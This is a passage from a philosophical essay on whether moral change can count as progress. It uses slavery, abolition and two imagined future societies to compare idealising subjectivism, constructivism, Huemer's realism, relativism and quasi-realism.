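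The reply is weaker if abolition breaks up the plantation and Ruth loses her home. It fails if all fifty are content and would stay so, because then nobody gains by being able to leave. Nussbaum would still call abolition an improvement, since her goal is for people to have the capability, whether or not they use it. A neutral preferentist can value the option to leave only if someone might want it. And if Ruth wants to be owned and to have no right to leave, as well as to keep her cabin and her work, abolition takes away something she wants, and a neutral judge has to count that as a loss.

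## The informed slaveholder

Asking what Ruth would choose after living in freedom was a way of correcting her preference without rejecting it for its content. Many philosophers would correct moral preferences in the same way. They propose that a moral change is progress when it moves people towards what they would want if they were well informed and had reflected properly. A planter could then be wrong about slavery much as a man is wrong to drink a glass of petrol that he thinks is gin. The planter's critics would only need to show that he would stop wanting slavery if he knew more.

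### What goes into an idealised preference

A person's idealised preference is what she would want after gaining information and reflecting well. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) calls the general view "idealizing subjectivism". On this view, something is valuable relative to a person if, only if, and because she would have certain attitudes towards it after some idealising procedure. The word "because" separates this view from moral realism. A realist may agree that a fully informed planter would oppose slavery, but thinks the planter would be discovering that slavery was wrong all along. An idealising preferentist thinks slavery is wrong relative to the planter because he would oppose it if he were fully informed.

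To apply the definition, we have to specify whose attitudes the procedure starts from, what information it adds and what kind of reflection follows. Four well-known accounts specify these differently.

Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), starts from a person's actual desires and asks which would survive if that person vividly and repeatedly pictured the relevant facts. He calls this process "cognitive psychotherapy" and counts the desires that survive it as rational. Brandt allows only information, not rewards or appeals to authority. If a planter still wants slavery after picturing every whipping and sale many times, Brandt's test counts his desire as rational.

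Peter Railton noticed in the 1980s that a fully informed person might want odd things for himself, and would have no use for a library, for example. Railton therefore asks what the informed self would want the actual self to want. A traveller who feels ill craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. His informed self would want him to want water. When Railton turns to morality, he leaves the individual's standpoint and asks what would be rational if everyone's interests counted equally. That makes slavery easy to condemn, but only because he has assumed that everyone's interests count equally, which a slaveholder rejects.

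In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith also treats the idealised self as an adviser, but he expects more from reflection. In his view, a fully rational person's desires must form a coherent and unified set that she could justify. He also holds that all fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in given circumstances, and that moral facts depend on this convergence. Smith's *A constitutivist theory of reasons* (2013) describes two basic requirements of rationality. A person's beliefs should fit her total evidence, and her desire for a means should reflect how strongly she desires the end and how likely the means is to work. If a planter wants slavery partly because he thinks it keeps his workers fed and content, his support for it should weaken as the evidence against that belief grows.

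Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed "coherent extrapolated volition" in 2004 as a goal for a very powerful AI system. The goal is based on what all human beings would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were each, in a phrase Carlsmith quotes, "more the person you wished you were". The system would act where these extrapolated wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted.

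Carlsmith suspects that such views seem more attractive than they should because people picture only the simplest kind of correction. In his examples, Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, unaware that it is an unconscious robot. Denny is inclined to spend $10,000 on a grand piano, though he knows the money would save several lives if he gave it to a malaria charity. He would give it away if he imagined those lives more vividly. Harriet wants a colleague to suffer and wishes that she didn't. Only Alfred has made a plain factual mistake. For Denny and Harriet, the procedure has to determine which of their attitudes should give way.

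### Three slaveholders

Edmund, an invented planter, believes that the people he owns are content, that they soon get over the sale of a child, and that they would starve if he freed them. He also wants them to live well. If he learned that all three beliefs were false, he would want them to be free. Under any of the four accounts, we can call Edmund mistaken about slavery without appealing to a standard outside his own concerns.

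This works only if Edmund's preference depends on his beliefs. If he learned the truth and at once found another excuse for slavery, then another when that one failed, his beliefs would be justifying a preference he held for other reasons, and correcting them wouldn't change it. Edmund may also prefer not to know. Carlsmith asks whether a procedure should force full information on someone who would rather protect his self-deceptions. A planter who avoids the slave quarters to protect his peace of mind is such a person, and if we respect his wish, idealisation can't correct even his factual errors.

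Thomas Jefferson condemned slavery and continued to profit from it. He owned more than 600 people during his life and freed very few of them. In *Notes on the State of Virginia*, written in the 1780s, he wrote of slavery, "I tremble for my country when I reflect that God is just". It is natural to describe him as weak-willed. Carlsmith's example of this is Ernesto, who is trapped under a boulder and can't bear to cut off his hand, although on calm reflection he would want himself to do it. If Jefferson was like Ernesto, a law that freed his slaves would have made him do what he already thought right.

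Jefferson described his own position differently. In an 1820 letter to John Holmes, he compared slavery to holding a "wolf by the ear" and wrote that "justice is in one scale, and self-preservation in the other". He claimed he would readily give up the property if the country could free the enslaved and send them abroad. On this account, he was afraid of what freed people would do, not weak-willed. In the *Notes* he had also suspected that Black people were naturally inferior. These fears and suspicions were beliefs that information could correct, so Jefferson was partly like Edmund.

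Even if we set those beliefs aside, it is not obvious that his judgment against slavery should prevail over his wish for a comfortable life. Carlsmith raises this doubt about Harriet, who wants her colleague to suffer but also wants to lose that desire. Both attitudes are hers, and it is unclear why a wish about her desires should have more authority than the desires themselves. An economist might say that Jefferson's real preference was the one he acted on for fifty years. To call him weak-willed, we have to side with his reflective judgment, as most people would.

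The third slaveholder, Silas, is also invented. He knows what slavery does to the people he owns and can picture it as vividly as Mary Prince could describe it. He gives their suffering no weight, though he neither hates them nor thinks them inferior, and he has arranged his life consistently around wealth and the company of other planters. He admits that he would want to be free in their place, but he sees no reason to act as if he were in it. Silas would gain nothing from Brandt's therapy, and his preferences are already coherent. Idealisation will leave him as he is unless it adds a concern for others that he does not have.

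### The coherent Caligula

Constructivists have argued over examples like Silas for decades. Some constructivists explain only part of ethics, such as justice, but a global constructivist tries to explain every reason for action as the result of a procedure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* explains that she cannot begin by assuming that some particular reasons are good ones, because she would then have to explain those as well. Her procedure can use only formal conditions such as consistency and coherence. This restriction closely resembles neutrality about preference change, since both forbid a judge to favour an attitude for its content.

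Sharon Street, who calls her view Humean constructivism, accepts the consequence. She holds that what a person has reason to do depends largely on the values that person starts with, so people with very different starting values may end up with very different reasons. Street discusses an example from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, an "ideally coherent Caligula" who values torturing people for fun above everything else and whose attitudes meet every formal condition. On Street's view, this Caligula has no reason to stop. Many philosophers regard this as a serious problem for her theory.

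Street replies that anyone who fitted the description would be so unlike a human being that our ordinary reactions to him are a poor guide. The reply has some force for Caligula, because hardly anyone builds a whole life around torture. It has much less for Silas. He wants money, comfort and the respect of his neighbours, as most people do, and differs from a decent man mainly in whose suffering he ignores. Slave societies must have contained many people who came close to fitting his description.

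A Humean constructivist can still oppose Silas. She has reason to stop him if she cares about the people he owns, and they have every reason to resist. She can consider abolition an improvement by her standards, by theirs and by Edmund's, but she cannot say that Silas has misunderstood his own reasons.

### Does consistency require valuing others?

Kantian constructivists deny that Silas is consistent. They think the formal conditions lead everyone to the same moral conclusions, whatever values they start with. Kenneth Walden describes the dispute as being about whether "practical reason as such", the generic capacity all agents share, can ground correct moral judgments without relying on anyone's particular values.

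The best-known argument that it can comes from Christine Korsgaard, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) sets it out. Applied to Silas, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Silas can step back from a desire and ask whether he has reason to act on it.
2. When he decides that wealth is worth pursuing, he gives it value by choosing it. It had none independently of anyone's choice.
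3. He must therefore value the source of that value, which is his capacity for rational choice. Korsgaard, following Kant, calls this capacity "humanity".
4. The people he owns have the same capacity, so he has to value it in them too or be incoherent.

Korsgaard gives the example of a Mafioso who decides what to do out of loyalty to his gang but cannot justify his conduct on principles that everyone could share. She thinks he fails as a rational agent. Silas's identity as a planter would fail for the same reason.

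If the argument works, it gives a neutral preferentist a way to tell abolition from restoration, which the symmetry argument seemed to rule out. If no informed and consistent person could favour slavery, no society of such people could have a mirror image. Abolition would then move every society towards what all its members would want on reflection, and restoration would move it away.

Critics have attacked the third step in particular, because a thing can be necessary for something valuable without being valuable itself. A detective's brilliant solution requires a crime, but that does not make the crime good. Similarly, Silas's capacity for choice could give his ends their value without having any of its own. Other critics suspect that Korsgaard has assumed from the start that humanity is valuable, which would make her a realist. The fourth step looks just as doubtful. Silas may value his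 capacity for choice because it is *his*, so it does not follow that he must value everybody else's. Hare met a similar obstacle in trying to move John Wood from his own preferences to Mary Prince's.

Korsgaard answers that some standards are part of being a certain kind of thing. Just as a building that cannot shelter anyone is hardly a house, a person who does not govern himself by universal principles is hardly an agent. David Enoch objected in a 2006 article that someone might not care whether he counts as an agent. He could be a "shmagent", who does everything an agent does except meet the disputed standard. Silas plans, chooses, keeps his accounts and gets what he wants, and he can do all this whether or not philosophers call it agency. The Kantian has to show that Silas would lack something he already has reason to want, and so far that seems to be the hardest part of the argument.

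### Choosing the procedure

Even if we set Silas aside and consider only people like Edmund, whose preferences do respond to information, we still have to decide how to inform them. Edmund could learn the truth about slavery by spending a month in the quarters, listening to the people he owns, or by reading a report after training himself to treat sympathy as a distraction. Both routes could teach him the same facts, but the first might make him an abolitionist and the second might make him like Silas.

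Carlsmith's main objection to idealising views concerns choices of this kind. He considers three ways to pick the right procedure and finds problems with each.

The procedure might be the best one regardless of what anyone thinks of it. Full information is the strongest candidate, because it leaves nothing to learn. But a fully informed being would be nothing like Edmund. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light for a purpose no human can grasp. It is not clear why Carlsmith should defer to him. Full information also would not settle conflicts between a person's values, especially if, as these theories usually assume, facts alone cannot determine what anyone should want. And if we add empathy, calm or vivid imagination to the procedure, we are adding qualities that we happen to admire.

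Each person's actual attitudes might determine the procedure instead. Edmund would then reflect in whatever way he now thinks best. But he may be torn between several ways, or may endorse a bad one. A planter who trusts only sermons that defend slavery would reflect on those sermons and keep his views.

The remaining option is to use the procedure that a person would choose if he were already idealised. This is circular, because we need an idealising procedure to find out what he would choose. A test that accepts any procedure endorsed by the people who have gone through it is too easy to pass. Someone brainwashed into new values will probably approve of the brainwashing. The cold training that turned Edmund into Silas would pass the test, since Silas would be glad to have lost his illusions.

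Neutral preferentists might hope to distinguish persuasion from manipulation without relying on content. Carlsmith discusses the suggestion that we distrust any influence that could have convinced a person of anything. An orator who could have made Edmund love or hate slavery equally well has told him nothing about it. Mary Prince's story would pass this test, because it could hardly have worked as an advertisement for slavery. Yet people also become attached to whatever family or town they grow up in, and few would call that manipulation. Some manipulation also depends on content. Carlsmith imagines a novel, free of falsehoods and plain logical errors, that regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who knows this has to decide whether an ideal version of himself would read it, and the answer depends on whether he uses his current values or his later ones.

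Idealisation can still be useful. Carlsmith allows that many procedures may agree on some questions even if they disagree on others, and that a person can reasonably give weight to such agreement. Almost any serious inquiry would correct Edmund's belief that parents soon get over the sale of a child. A judge who relies only on such corrections needs few values beyond respect for evidence, but she cannot claim that the procedure itself determines how much Edmund's sympathy should count.

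### Would reflection bring people together?

The choice of procedure and the problem of Silas would both matter less if thorough reflection tended to bring people to the same conclusions. The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse examine this question in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from the research group Forethought. They think that even under reasonably good conditions, and even with superintelligent AI advisers, most people with power are unlikely to come to understand correctly what makes the future good and be motivated to pursue it.

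They grant that much moral disagreement is about facts, and that better advice would remove many errors. People with very different outlooks already value health, wealth and autonomy. But these goods are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may not last once people have plenty of them and turn to what they want for its own sake. People also have strong reasons to conform. The president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy in 1890, after intense pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Agreement reached under pressure, like that of the countries Britain pushed to give up slavery, is little evidence of what people would have concluded by reflecting.

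Forethought also points out that people have done very little moral reflection so far. Two people who start at the same spot will still be close together after each walks ten metres in any direction, but may be far apart after a hundred miles. If their reflection is a random walk, the typical gap between them after *n* steps each is √(2*n*), which is 10 after 50 steps and 100 after 5,000.

The result changes if something also draws them towards a common point. Suppose that before each random step, both people move a tenth of the way towards that point. This shrinks the average squared gap to 0.81 of its size, and the two random steps then add 2. The average squared gap stops growing at 2 ÷ 0.19, or about 10.5, so the typical gap never exceeds about 3.2 however long they reflect. If they are drawn towards different points, they will end up roughly as far apart as those points are. Edmund and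 an abolitionist both care about the people on the plantation, which could draw them together, but Silas and the abolitionist share no such concern.

A moral realist may expect the truth to exert this pull. Forethought agrees that convergence is more likely if moral realism is true, but sees two obstacles. The correct morality might seem so alien that people would not act on it even if they believed it. And if moral beliefs motivate people strongly, those who dislike the likely conclusions may avoid learning them. If realism is false, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect still less convergence. People would have to give the same answers to many open ethical questions, such as what well-being consists of and how to trade one good against another. They would also have to agree on how to reflect, including how much weight to give their first intuitions.

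The argument is persuasive about the best possible future, but agreeing on that future requires agreeing even on which kinds of experience are most valuable and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. Two people could disagree about all of this and still both reject slavery. The essay therefore gives little reason to think that informed people would divide over slavery as widely as they might over utopia.

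It does give a reason to doubt that reflection ended slavery. Forethought attributes much past progress to oppressed groups who argued, protested and organised on their own behalf. The uprising in Jamaica helped bring about emancipation, and the rebels did not need planters to think more deeply. If people like Silas were common, only pressure of this kind would have moved them.

### Progress from a starting point

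Idealisation can strengthen the case for abolition in the 90/10 society. Suppose that, of the 90 who favour slavery at the earlier date, 60 are like Edmund, 20 are like a weak-willed Jefferson and 10 are like Silas. If all of them were informed and acted on their reflective judgment, 90 people would favour freedom and 10 would favour slavery. Abolition would then move the society towards what most of its free members would already have wanted if they had known more, and justifying it would not require the later generation's approval.

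The judge can also treat restoration differently from abolition. In the society that restores slavery, 90 people begin by favouring freedom. If they would still favour it with full information, restoring slavery moves the society away from their informed preference. In a mirror society, 80 of these 90 would have to come to favour slavery as they learned more, and it is hard to think what information would change their minds in this way. Idealisation therefore distinguishes abolition from restoration without giving weight to what a preference is for, but only because of how people would in fact respond to information.

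With 20 Edmunds, 10 Jeffersons and 60 Silases, however, the informed count is 60 for slavery and 40 for freedom. Nobody can now put the planters of Virginia or Jamaica through Brandt's therapy to find out which mixture is more accurate. The old defences of slavery, such as the claim that slaves were happy, are a little evidence, since people would hardly have bothered with them if they expected their audience to be indifferent. But they are better evidence about the audience than about the planters, who may not have believed any of them.

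The kind of progress also differs between the three men. In *The Varieties of Moral Improvement*, Arruda (2016) argues that constructivists have to explain moral progress as people becoming better moral agents, which includes being moved by the right kind of moral judgments. She concludes that neither Street's constructivism nor Korsgaard's can fully explain this, and prefers Carla Bagnoli's version. Edmund improves in Arruda's sense if he learns the truth and changes his mind, and Jefferson would have improved if he had acted on what he believed. Silas does not improve when the law frees the people he owns.

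An idealising preferentist can thus call abolition an improvement relative to the values Edmund and Jefferson started with, but she can call it an improvement relative to everyone's values only if the Kantian is right about Silas or there are no people like him. Suppose a foreign navy forces abolition on the society with 60 Silases. Abolition then moves the free population away from what most of them would want on reflection, so the case for calling it progress has to rest on the fifty people they owned.

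## Judging the morals of a future society

So far, everyone who has judged abolition has looked back on it and shared the values it led to. A change that leads to values we do not hold is harder to judge. Suppose that by the year 2200 our society has split into two countries, Arden and Breck. Arden has closed its prisons because its people think that locking anyone in a cell is barbaric, whatever they have done. Breck has brought back slavery, and its free people approve of this almost unanimously and regard our objections as squeamish. Each country sees its own history as a gradual improvement leading to its present values, as we would expect if those values had followed a random walk.

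Most people today would say that Breck has become worse. Many would be unsure about Arden but would admit that it could be right even if they disagree with it. A metaethical preferentist has to explain how Breck can be wrong rather than merely different from us, and how Arden could be right about something we have missed.

### The realist's answer

For a moral realist, agreement in Breck doesn't make slavery just. If slavery is unjust whatever anyone thinks, Breck has declined. Whether Arden has improved depends on whether imprisonment really is wrong. The realist can therefore keep both of our judgments, but she has difficulty explaining how anyone knows the moral facts, since the masters of Breck are as confident as we are.

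Michael Huemer argues in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016) that values have become steadily more liberal because liberalism is correct. He uses "liberalism" to mean a broad outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects individual dignity and opposes needless coercion and violence. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, but about half are now, and every country has outlawed slavery.

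Huemer thinks moral change does not look like a random walk, because changes on many separate issues fit one coherent outlook, have run in the same direction for centuries and have reached nearly every society. Biological evolution is too slow to explain them. Racists did not suddenly start having fewer children than other Americans in the 1960s, when segregation ended. If slavery disappeared only because it did not suit industry, the spread of democracy and votes for women in the same period would be a coincidence.

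His own explanation requires only a few people who are slightly less biased than their neighbours. They notice some of their society's errors, though rarely all. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists. Such reformers tend to argue better than their opponents and to hold more influential positions, so opinion moves a little closer to the truth, and the next generation of reformers starts from there.

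Even a small advantage for the truth would eventually outweigh chance. Suppose opinion moves one unit at each step, towards the truth 55 per cent of the time and away from it 45 per cent of the time. On average it gains a tenth of a unit per step, or 10 units after 100 steps, which is about the same as the typical variation due to chance. After 10,000 steps the average gain is 1,000 units, and the typical variation is only about 100. But better slogans or a stronger navy could also give one side a 55 per cent chance, and the same calculation would apply.

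Huemer does not claim that the injustice of slavery pushed anyone into abolishing it. He accepts that moral facts may cause nothing, and argues that they can still make an event predictable:

1. Human moral beliefs tend to become more accurate over time.
2. Slavery is seriously unjust.
3. So people would probably come to regard slavery as seriously unjust.
4. People tend to abolish practices that they generally regard as seriously unjust.
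5. So people would probably abolish slavery.

If slavery spread from Breck to the rest of the world, a philosopher there could give a matching argument starting from the injustice of abolition. Huemer's partial reply is that self-interest and group loyalty easily explain why people believe that their own group is superior and may take what others have, while belief in the equality of all persons goes against both. The masters of Breck profit from their opinion, so we have a reason to distrust it besides our disagreement with them. This reply helps less in judging Arden, because people who fear crime have an interest in keeping prisons and people who expect to be imprisoned have an interest in closing them.

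The historical evidence is also weaker than Huemer suggests. He finds it difficult to think of any issue on which attitudes have become less liberal, but Europeans built the Atlantic slave system centuries after medieval lawyers had called slavery contrary to natural law. The liberal changes were also not independent of one another, as the links between antislavery, women's rights and British diplomacy show. If one reform supplied the people and arguments for the next, their shared outlook is hardly a coincidence.

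### Contingent causes

Huemer was replying partly to the "Darwinian dilemma" that Sharon Street posed for realists in 2006. Street argued that natural selection has strongly shaped our moral attitudes. If selection had nothing to do with moral truth, our attitudes could match that truth only by luck. If there was a connection, selection must have favoured ancestors who grasped moral truths. But the better scientific explanation is that selection favoured attitudes that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Huemer's evidence weakens this argument, since recent moral changes have been too fast for biology to explain.

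A similar dilemma arises without appeal to biology. People copy their friends, reject what rival groups believe and reason from whatever values they already hold. These influences do not reliably lead to moral truth as the realist understands it. If they are unconnected to the moral facts, our moral beliefs probably do not match those facts. If they are connected, the realist has to explain how, and Huemer's explanation requires both facts that cause nothing and a power of intuition that detects them.

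Social science offers explanations that are easier to test. One hypothesis is that trade between countries makes their people think better of one another, which makes war less likely. It relies on familiar causes and predicts more peace where there is more trade. Huemer's account does not predict when or where a reformer will grasp a moral truth, and an observer could not tell her apart from a reformer who had made a persuasive mistake. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, likewise argues that the historical evidence fits antirealism better than it fits Huemer's view.

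Huemer can reply that mathematical facts do not cause anything either, yet we know some of them. This shows that a fact can be knowable without having effects. But mathematicians can usually settle disagreements with a proof, and nobody has a proof that would convince the masters of Breck.

The argument from contingency assumes that some moral progress has occurred. It targets "non-naturalist" realism, the view that moral facts have no causal effects and that we know them by intuition. Realists who identify moral facts with natural ones can accept the argument, and so can Kantian constructivists and quasi-realists. We may therefore be able to accept the realist's simple verdict on Breck without accepting Huemer's theory of how we know it.

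### By whose norms?

On the simplest form of relativism, restoring slavery was progress by Breck's norms and decline by ours. If we ask a relativist of this kind which country has really improved, she can only ask whose norms we mean. Sodoma (2019), in *Moral Relativism and the Possibility of Moral Progress*, explains that judging progress seems to require a standard that applies beyond one context, but relativists hold that moral norms are valid only within a context.

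Sodoma thinks that relativists often make this worse by treating communities as free of internal conflict. Breck's enslaved people live there too, and if they reject slavery, "Breck's norms" are only the norms of its free people. A relativist who recognises this can explain how conflict within Breck might lead to change, but she still needs a standard for judging whether the change is good or bad.

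Sodoma takes a standard of moral progress from the philosopher J. David Velleman, who argues that some forms of relativism, including his own, imply one. The standard is intelligibility, roughly how well a community's way of life allows people to make sense of themselves and one another. For Sodoma, a typical improvement is closing a "hermeneutical gap", a lack of shared concepts that prevents people from understanding some part of their experience.

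By this standard we could criticise much of real slavery, including the failure of Mary Prince's owners to understand her wish for freedom. But a slave society need not involve such misunderstandings. Silas, the informed slaveholder, understands the people he owns perfectly well, and if Breck's masters are like him, we may find little to criticise in Breck by this standard. It is also debatable whether a view with such a standard is still relativism, since at least one value is not local if greater intelligibility is an improvement everywhere. Sodoma addresses this question directly.

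### How an expressivist can speak of progress

Unlike a relativist, an expressivist does not treat "slavery is wrong" as a claim about anybody's norms, including the speaker's own. Simon Blackburn, who began the quasi-realist programme in the 1980s, tries to recover the rest of ordinary moral talk from this starting point. Bex-Priestley (2018), in *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism*, sets out the main moves, which we can apply to Breck as follows:

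1. "Slavery is wrong" expresses disapproval of slavery.
2. Calling a judgment true is just a way of making that judgment again. "It is true that slavery is wrong" therefore expresses the same disapproval.
3. "Slavery would be wrong even if we all approved of it" expresses disapproval of slavery in every situation, including one in which we have come to like it. Breck is in that situation.
4. To call a change progress is to endorse it from a standpoint we hold. We oppose slavery, so we judge that Breck has declined.
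5. We also approve of some ways of forming opinions. Blackburn admires information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence. To think that we may be mistaken is to recognise that an opinion of ours might not survive if we had more of these qualities.

The last step lets an expressivist take Arden seriously. Suppose Arden closed its prisons after generations of studying what imprisonment does to prisoners, their families and the victims of crime. The expressivist can admit that Arden's people know more about prisons than she does and may be right. If they had instead closed the prisons because a popular singer thought the buildings were ugly, she would have no such reason to defer to them. She judges both cases by her own standards of good judgment, which she can also revise. Blackburn compares this to standing on one part of a boat while inspecting the others.

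The symmetry argument does not force an expressivist to judge abolition and restoration alike, because she does not have to be neutral about preference change. An expressivist in Breck could go through the same five steps and conclude that his country had improved, but she can reply that he is wrong. Calling his conclusion as good as hers would itself be a moral judgment, and it is a judgment she rejects.

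This position is consistent, but many realists will find it unsatisfying because they want a reason to prefer freedom that does not depend on already opposing slavery. The quasi-realist can cite the suffering of the enslaved, which is real whatever anyone thinks of it. But she regards the judgment that this suffering counts against slavery as another attitude.

### Could we be the ones who are wrong?

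Andy Egan makes a more precise objection in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007). He grants that quasi-realism can make sense of many worries about moral error, but he argues that it implies that I cannot be fundamentally wrong about morality, although other people can.

Egan calls a belief stable if the believer would keep it through any change she would endorse as an improvement. Suppose the masters of Breck have read Mary Prince and reflected by their own standards, and their belief in slavery is stable. We still think they are mistaken. Suppose our opposition to slavery is stable too. If being mistaken means that some improvement would change our minds, then we cannot be mistaken. We would have a guarantee against an error that other people can make. Blackburn had said that it would be "unpardonably smug" to exempt himself from defects he sees in others, but his theory seems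 to exempt him.

Blackburn replied in 2009 that Egan had confused changes that *are* improvements with changes that the believer would *recognise* as improvements. A stable belief survives every change that the believer would recognise as an improvement, but it might not survive a real improvement that the believer could not recognise. If he is right, we could be stuck in error just as Breck's masters are.

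Ridge (2015), in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, considers Blackburn's reply sound but incomplete. Expressivists explain moral sentences by the states of mind they express, but as Sebastian Köhler had pointed out, Blackburn did not say what state of mind "my belief is stable, but it might be mistaken" expresses. It cannot be a worry that I would change my mind after improvements I endorsed, because calling my belief stable means that I would not.

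Ridge tries to fill the gap with a theory of the word "might". A passenger checking for traffic may believe that no cars are coming and add that she might be mistaken. On his account, she means roughly that acceptable standards of evidence do not rule out a car. Similarly, I could believe that no improvement *would* overturn my opposition to slavery while admitting that, for all my evidence shows, one *could*. Ridge thinks Egan's argument confuses these two claims. His distinction helps in practice, since nobody knows for certain that her moral beliefs are stable. But it may not capture the realist's worry that I might complete all the inquiry I could ever endorse and still be wrong.

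Bex-Priestley accepts that an expressivist cannot coherently have this worry. He imagines a great hall of possible observers, some better informed than others and some more sensitive. I admire Irene, who admires someone else, and the chain eventually reaches Edna, who sees no way to improve. When I doubt my opinion of prisons, I suspect that Edna disagrees with it. But if I knew that she and everyone else in the chain shared my opinion, there would be nobody left whose disagreement I could fear. Someone who started with very different values might end with a different observer, one I think is mistaken.

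He concludes that quasi-realists cannot say everything that realists say. He does not think this is bad, because expressivists can still make sense of ordinary moral discourse and gain an argument against an unhealthy kind of scepticism. *Gibbardian Humility* (2014) suggests that we can weaken Egan's objection by considering what kind of vice smugness is. This seems promising, because a person who listens carefully to Arden's case against prisons and is ready to change her mind is hardly smug, even if there is one doubt about herself that she cannot coherently express.

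An expressivist cannot easily fear that her deepest standards are corrupt in a way that no reflection she would accept could reveal. This is a real but fairly small drawback of expressivism. Information could have corrected many past moral errors, such as Edmund's beliefs about the people he owned, and an expressivist can still fear that she is making similar errors. A realist can fear the deeper corruption too, but she could not find out through any inquiry she would accept whether that fear was justified.

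### A copy of quasi-realism

The quasi-realist's moves may also work too easily. Streumer (2025), in *Quasi-Realism for Realists*, shows how to apply them to a crude view on which calling something "wrong" says that the speaker disapproves of it. On the natural reading of this view, a Londoner who calls slavery wrong and a master in Breck who denies it could both be saying something true.

Streumer avoids this by making the truth of a moral statement depend on the disapproval of whoever assesses it, not whoever made it. When we assess the master's denial that slavery is wrong, it is false, because we disapprove of slavery. When he assesses our statement that slavery is wrong, he finds it false. Neither of us therefore has to say that both statements are true.

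Streumer then treats other realist-sounding claims in the same way. "It is possible to be mistaken about whether slavery is wrong" ascribes a property that depends on our approving of being willing to revise our disapproval when we get new information. "Slavery would still be wrong if we did not think so" depends on our disapproving of slavery even in circumstances where we would have stopped disapproving of it. He argues that if quasi-realists can use these attitudes to escape relativism, so can "reductive" realists, who identify moral properties with ones we can describe in non-moral terms.

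Streumer imagines two communities with the same attitudes and moral talk, where expressivism is true of one and his modified realism is true of the other. He thinks their members could not find out which community they belonged to, and suggests that the difference between the two views is therefore unimportant.

But Streumer admits that "robust" realists, who deny that moral properties reduce to descriptive ones, may conclude that the moves do not work for anyone. If the moves can make even crude relativism sound like realism, perhaps they only hide the relativism. On both of the views he compares, we cannot judge from any single standpoint that the master's opinion of slavery and ours are both correct. He adds that this will not satisfy robust realists, who also deny that our opinion could be correct when assessed from our standpoint while the master's is correct when assessed from Breck's.

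This seems to be the main point in dispute. A quasi-realist can sincerely say that Breck has declined, but she cannot claim that anything beyond people's standpoints makes her judgment correct. Huemer can, although this may not help him persuade anyone in Breck. If a master says he has no intuition that slavery is wrong, Huemer can only reply that the master has failed to see that it is, and point to the interests that might have blinded him.

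### Stories that run in one direction

Another way to keep moral truth without realism is to compare moral change with progress in science. Even without a fixed procedure for choosing between theories, supporters of a better scientific theory can convince their colleagues that it is more coherent and fits the evidence better, and scientists may come to regard it as true. On this approach, we can recognise moral progress when we can convincingly describe the change from one moral view to another as learning, but not the change back.

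The story of abolition seems to run in one direction. Britons gave up an old excuse for slavery and heard from Mary Prince what being enslaved was like. It is hard to tell the reverse story, in which people learn more about slavery and discover that it was never cruel. If no such story is convincing, we can call "slavery is wrong" true.

Arden is more difficult. One historian might describe a country that closed its prisons after learning how they harm people, and another might describe a country without prisons that built some after learning how violent men harm their neighbours. If the stories are equally convincing, the claim that imprisonment is wrong is probably neither true nor false, which is uncomfortable for anyone who has to decide whether to send people to prison. The method also relies on our judgment of what counts as learning. The masters of Breck presumably tell a story about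 outgrowing the illusions of freedom, and we need our own standards to explain why it fails.

These accounts preserve different judgments about the two countries:

| View | Has Breck become worse? | Could Arden be right if we disagree? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-naturalist realism | Yes, whatever anyone thinks | Yes | It is hard to explain how we know facts that cause nothing |
| Simple relativism | Yes by our norms, no by those of its masters | Only by its own norms | Neither country has improved without qualification |
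| Relativism with a standard of intelligibility | Only if its people understand one another less well | Yes, if its people understand one another better | It may excuse slavery among people who understand one another |
| Quasi-realism | Yes, from a standpoint we hold | Yes, if better judgment would lead us to agree | We cannot easily make sense of our own fundamental error |
| One-directional stories | Yes, if the reverse story is not convincing | Only if its story runs in one direction | Some serious moral questions may have no true answer |

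### Should we defer to the future?

Karnofsky holds an informal version of the middle position between realism and the view that moral change is arbitrary. He calls himself a "moral quasi-realist", although he does not discuss Blackburn's theory of moral language. He does not think morality is objective, but he cares a great deal about what he would think of his present choices after reflecting and learning more. He compares this to taste in art, which he considers subjective even though he would like his own to become more highbrow.

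He aims to make choices that will still look good after ethics has improved. He counts later moral beliefs as an improvement only if the reader would consider the change progress, perhaps because it results from better knowledge and reasoning.

The distinction matters because a later society is not much like a wiser version of oneself. A person who keeps learning will usually judge better at sixty than at twenty, unless somebody has brainwashed him. Societies do not acquire their values only by learning and reflection. A moral idea may spread because it makes people happier or helps them solve practical problems. It may also spread because its believers have more children, or because it sounds good and makes people feel good about themselves.

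The balance between these causes can change. In a poor farming village, an idea that ruins the harvest will not last long, even if it sounds good. A rich society can survive the losses and keep the idea. The causes that produced some good changes in the past could therefore produce bad ones later, so even a good record would not show that we should trust the next change.

Before deferring to Arden or Breck, we would need to know why their values spread. If people in Breck came to approve of slavery because they grew rich, wanted servants and welcomed a flattering theory about who should serve them, their approval gives us no reason to reconsider our opposition to it. But we should want to know what people in Arden saw if they turned against prisons after spending time inside them.

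## Equal standing as the measure of progress

We may not have the evidence to find out why the values of Arden and Breck spread, but we could instead judge both countries by one general principle. The most popular candidate is equal standing, the principle that a society improves when it gives due weight to the interests of beings it used to disregard. Breck fails because its masters disregard the people they own. Arden passes if it closed its prisons because its people had begun to take prisoners' interests seriously, provided they still cared about the victims of crime.

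Buchanan and Powell distinguish two things that "equal standing" can mean. A being has moral standing if its interests matter for its own sake. Its moral status is how much those interests matter compared with others'. A planter who thought it wrong to whip enslaved people for fun, but put his smallest profit before their freedom, granted them standing but a low status. The law of 1834 was similar, since it protected apprentices' families but still made the apprentices work unpaid. Full emancipation required something closer to equal status.

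### Singer's escalator

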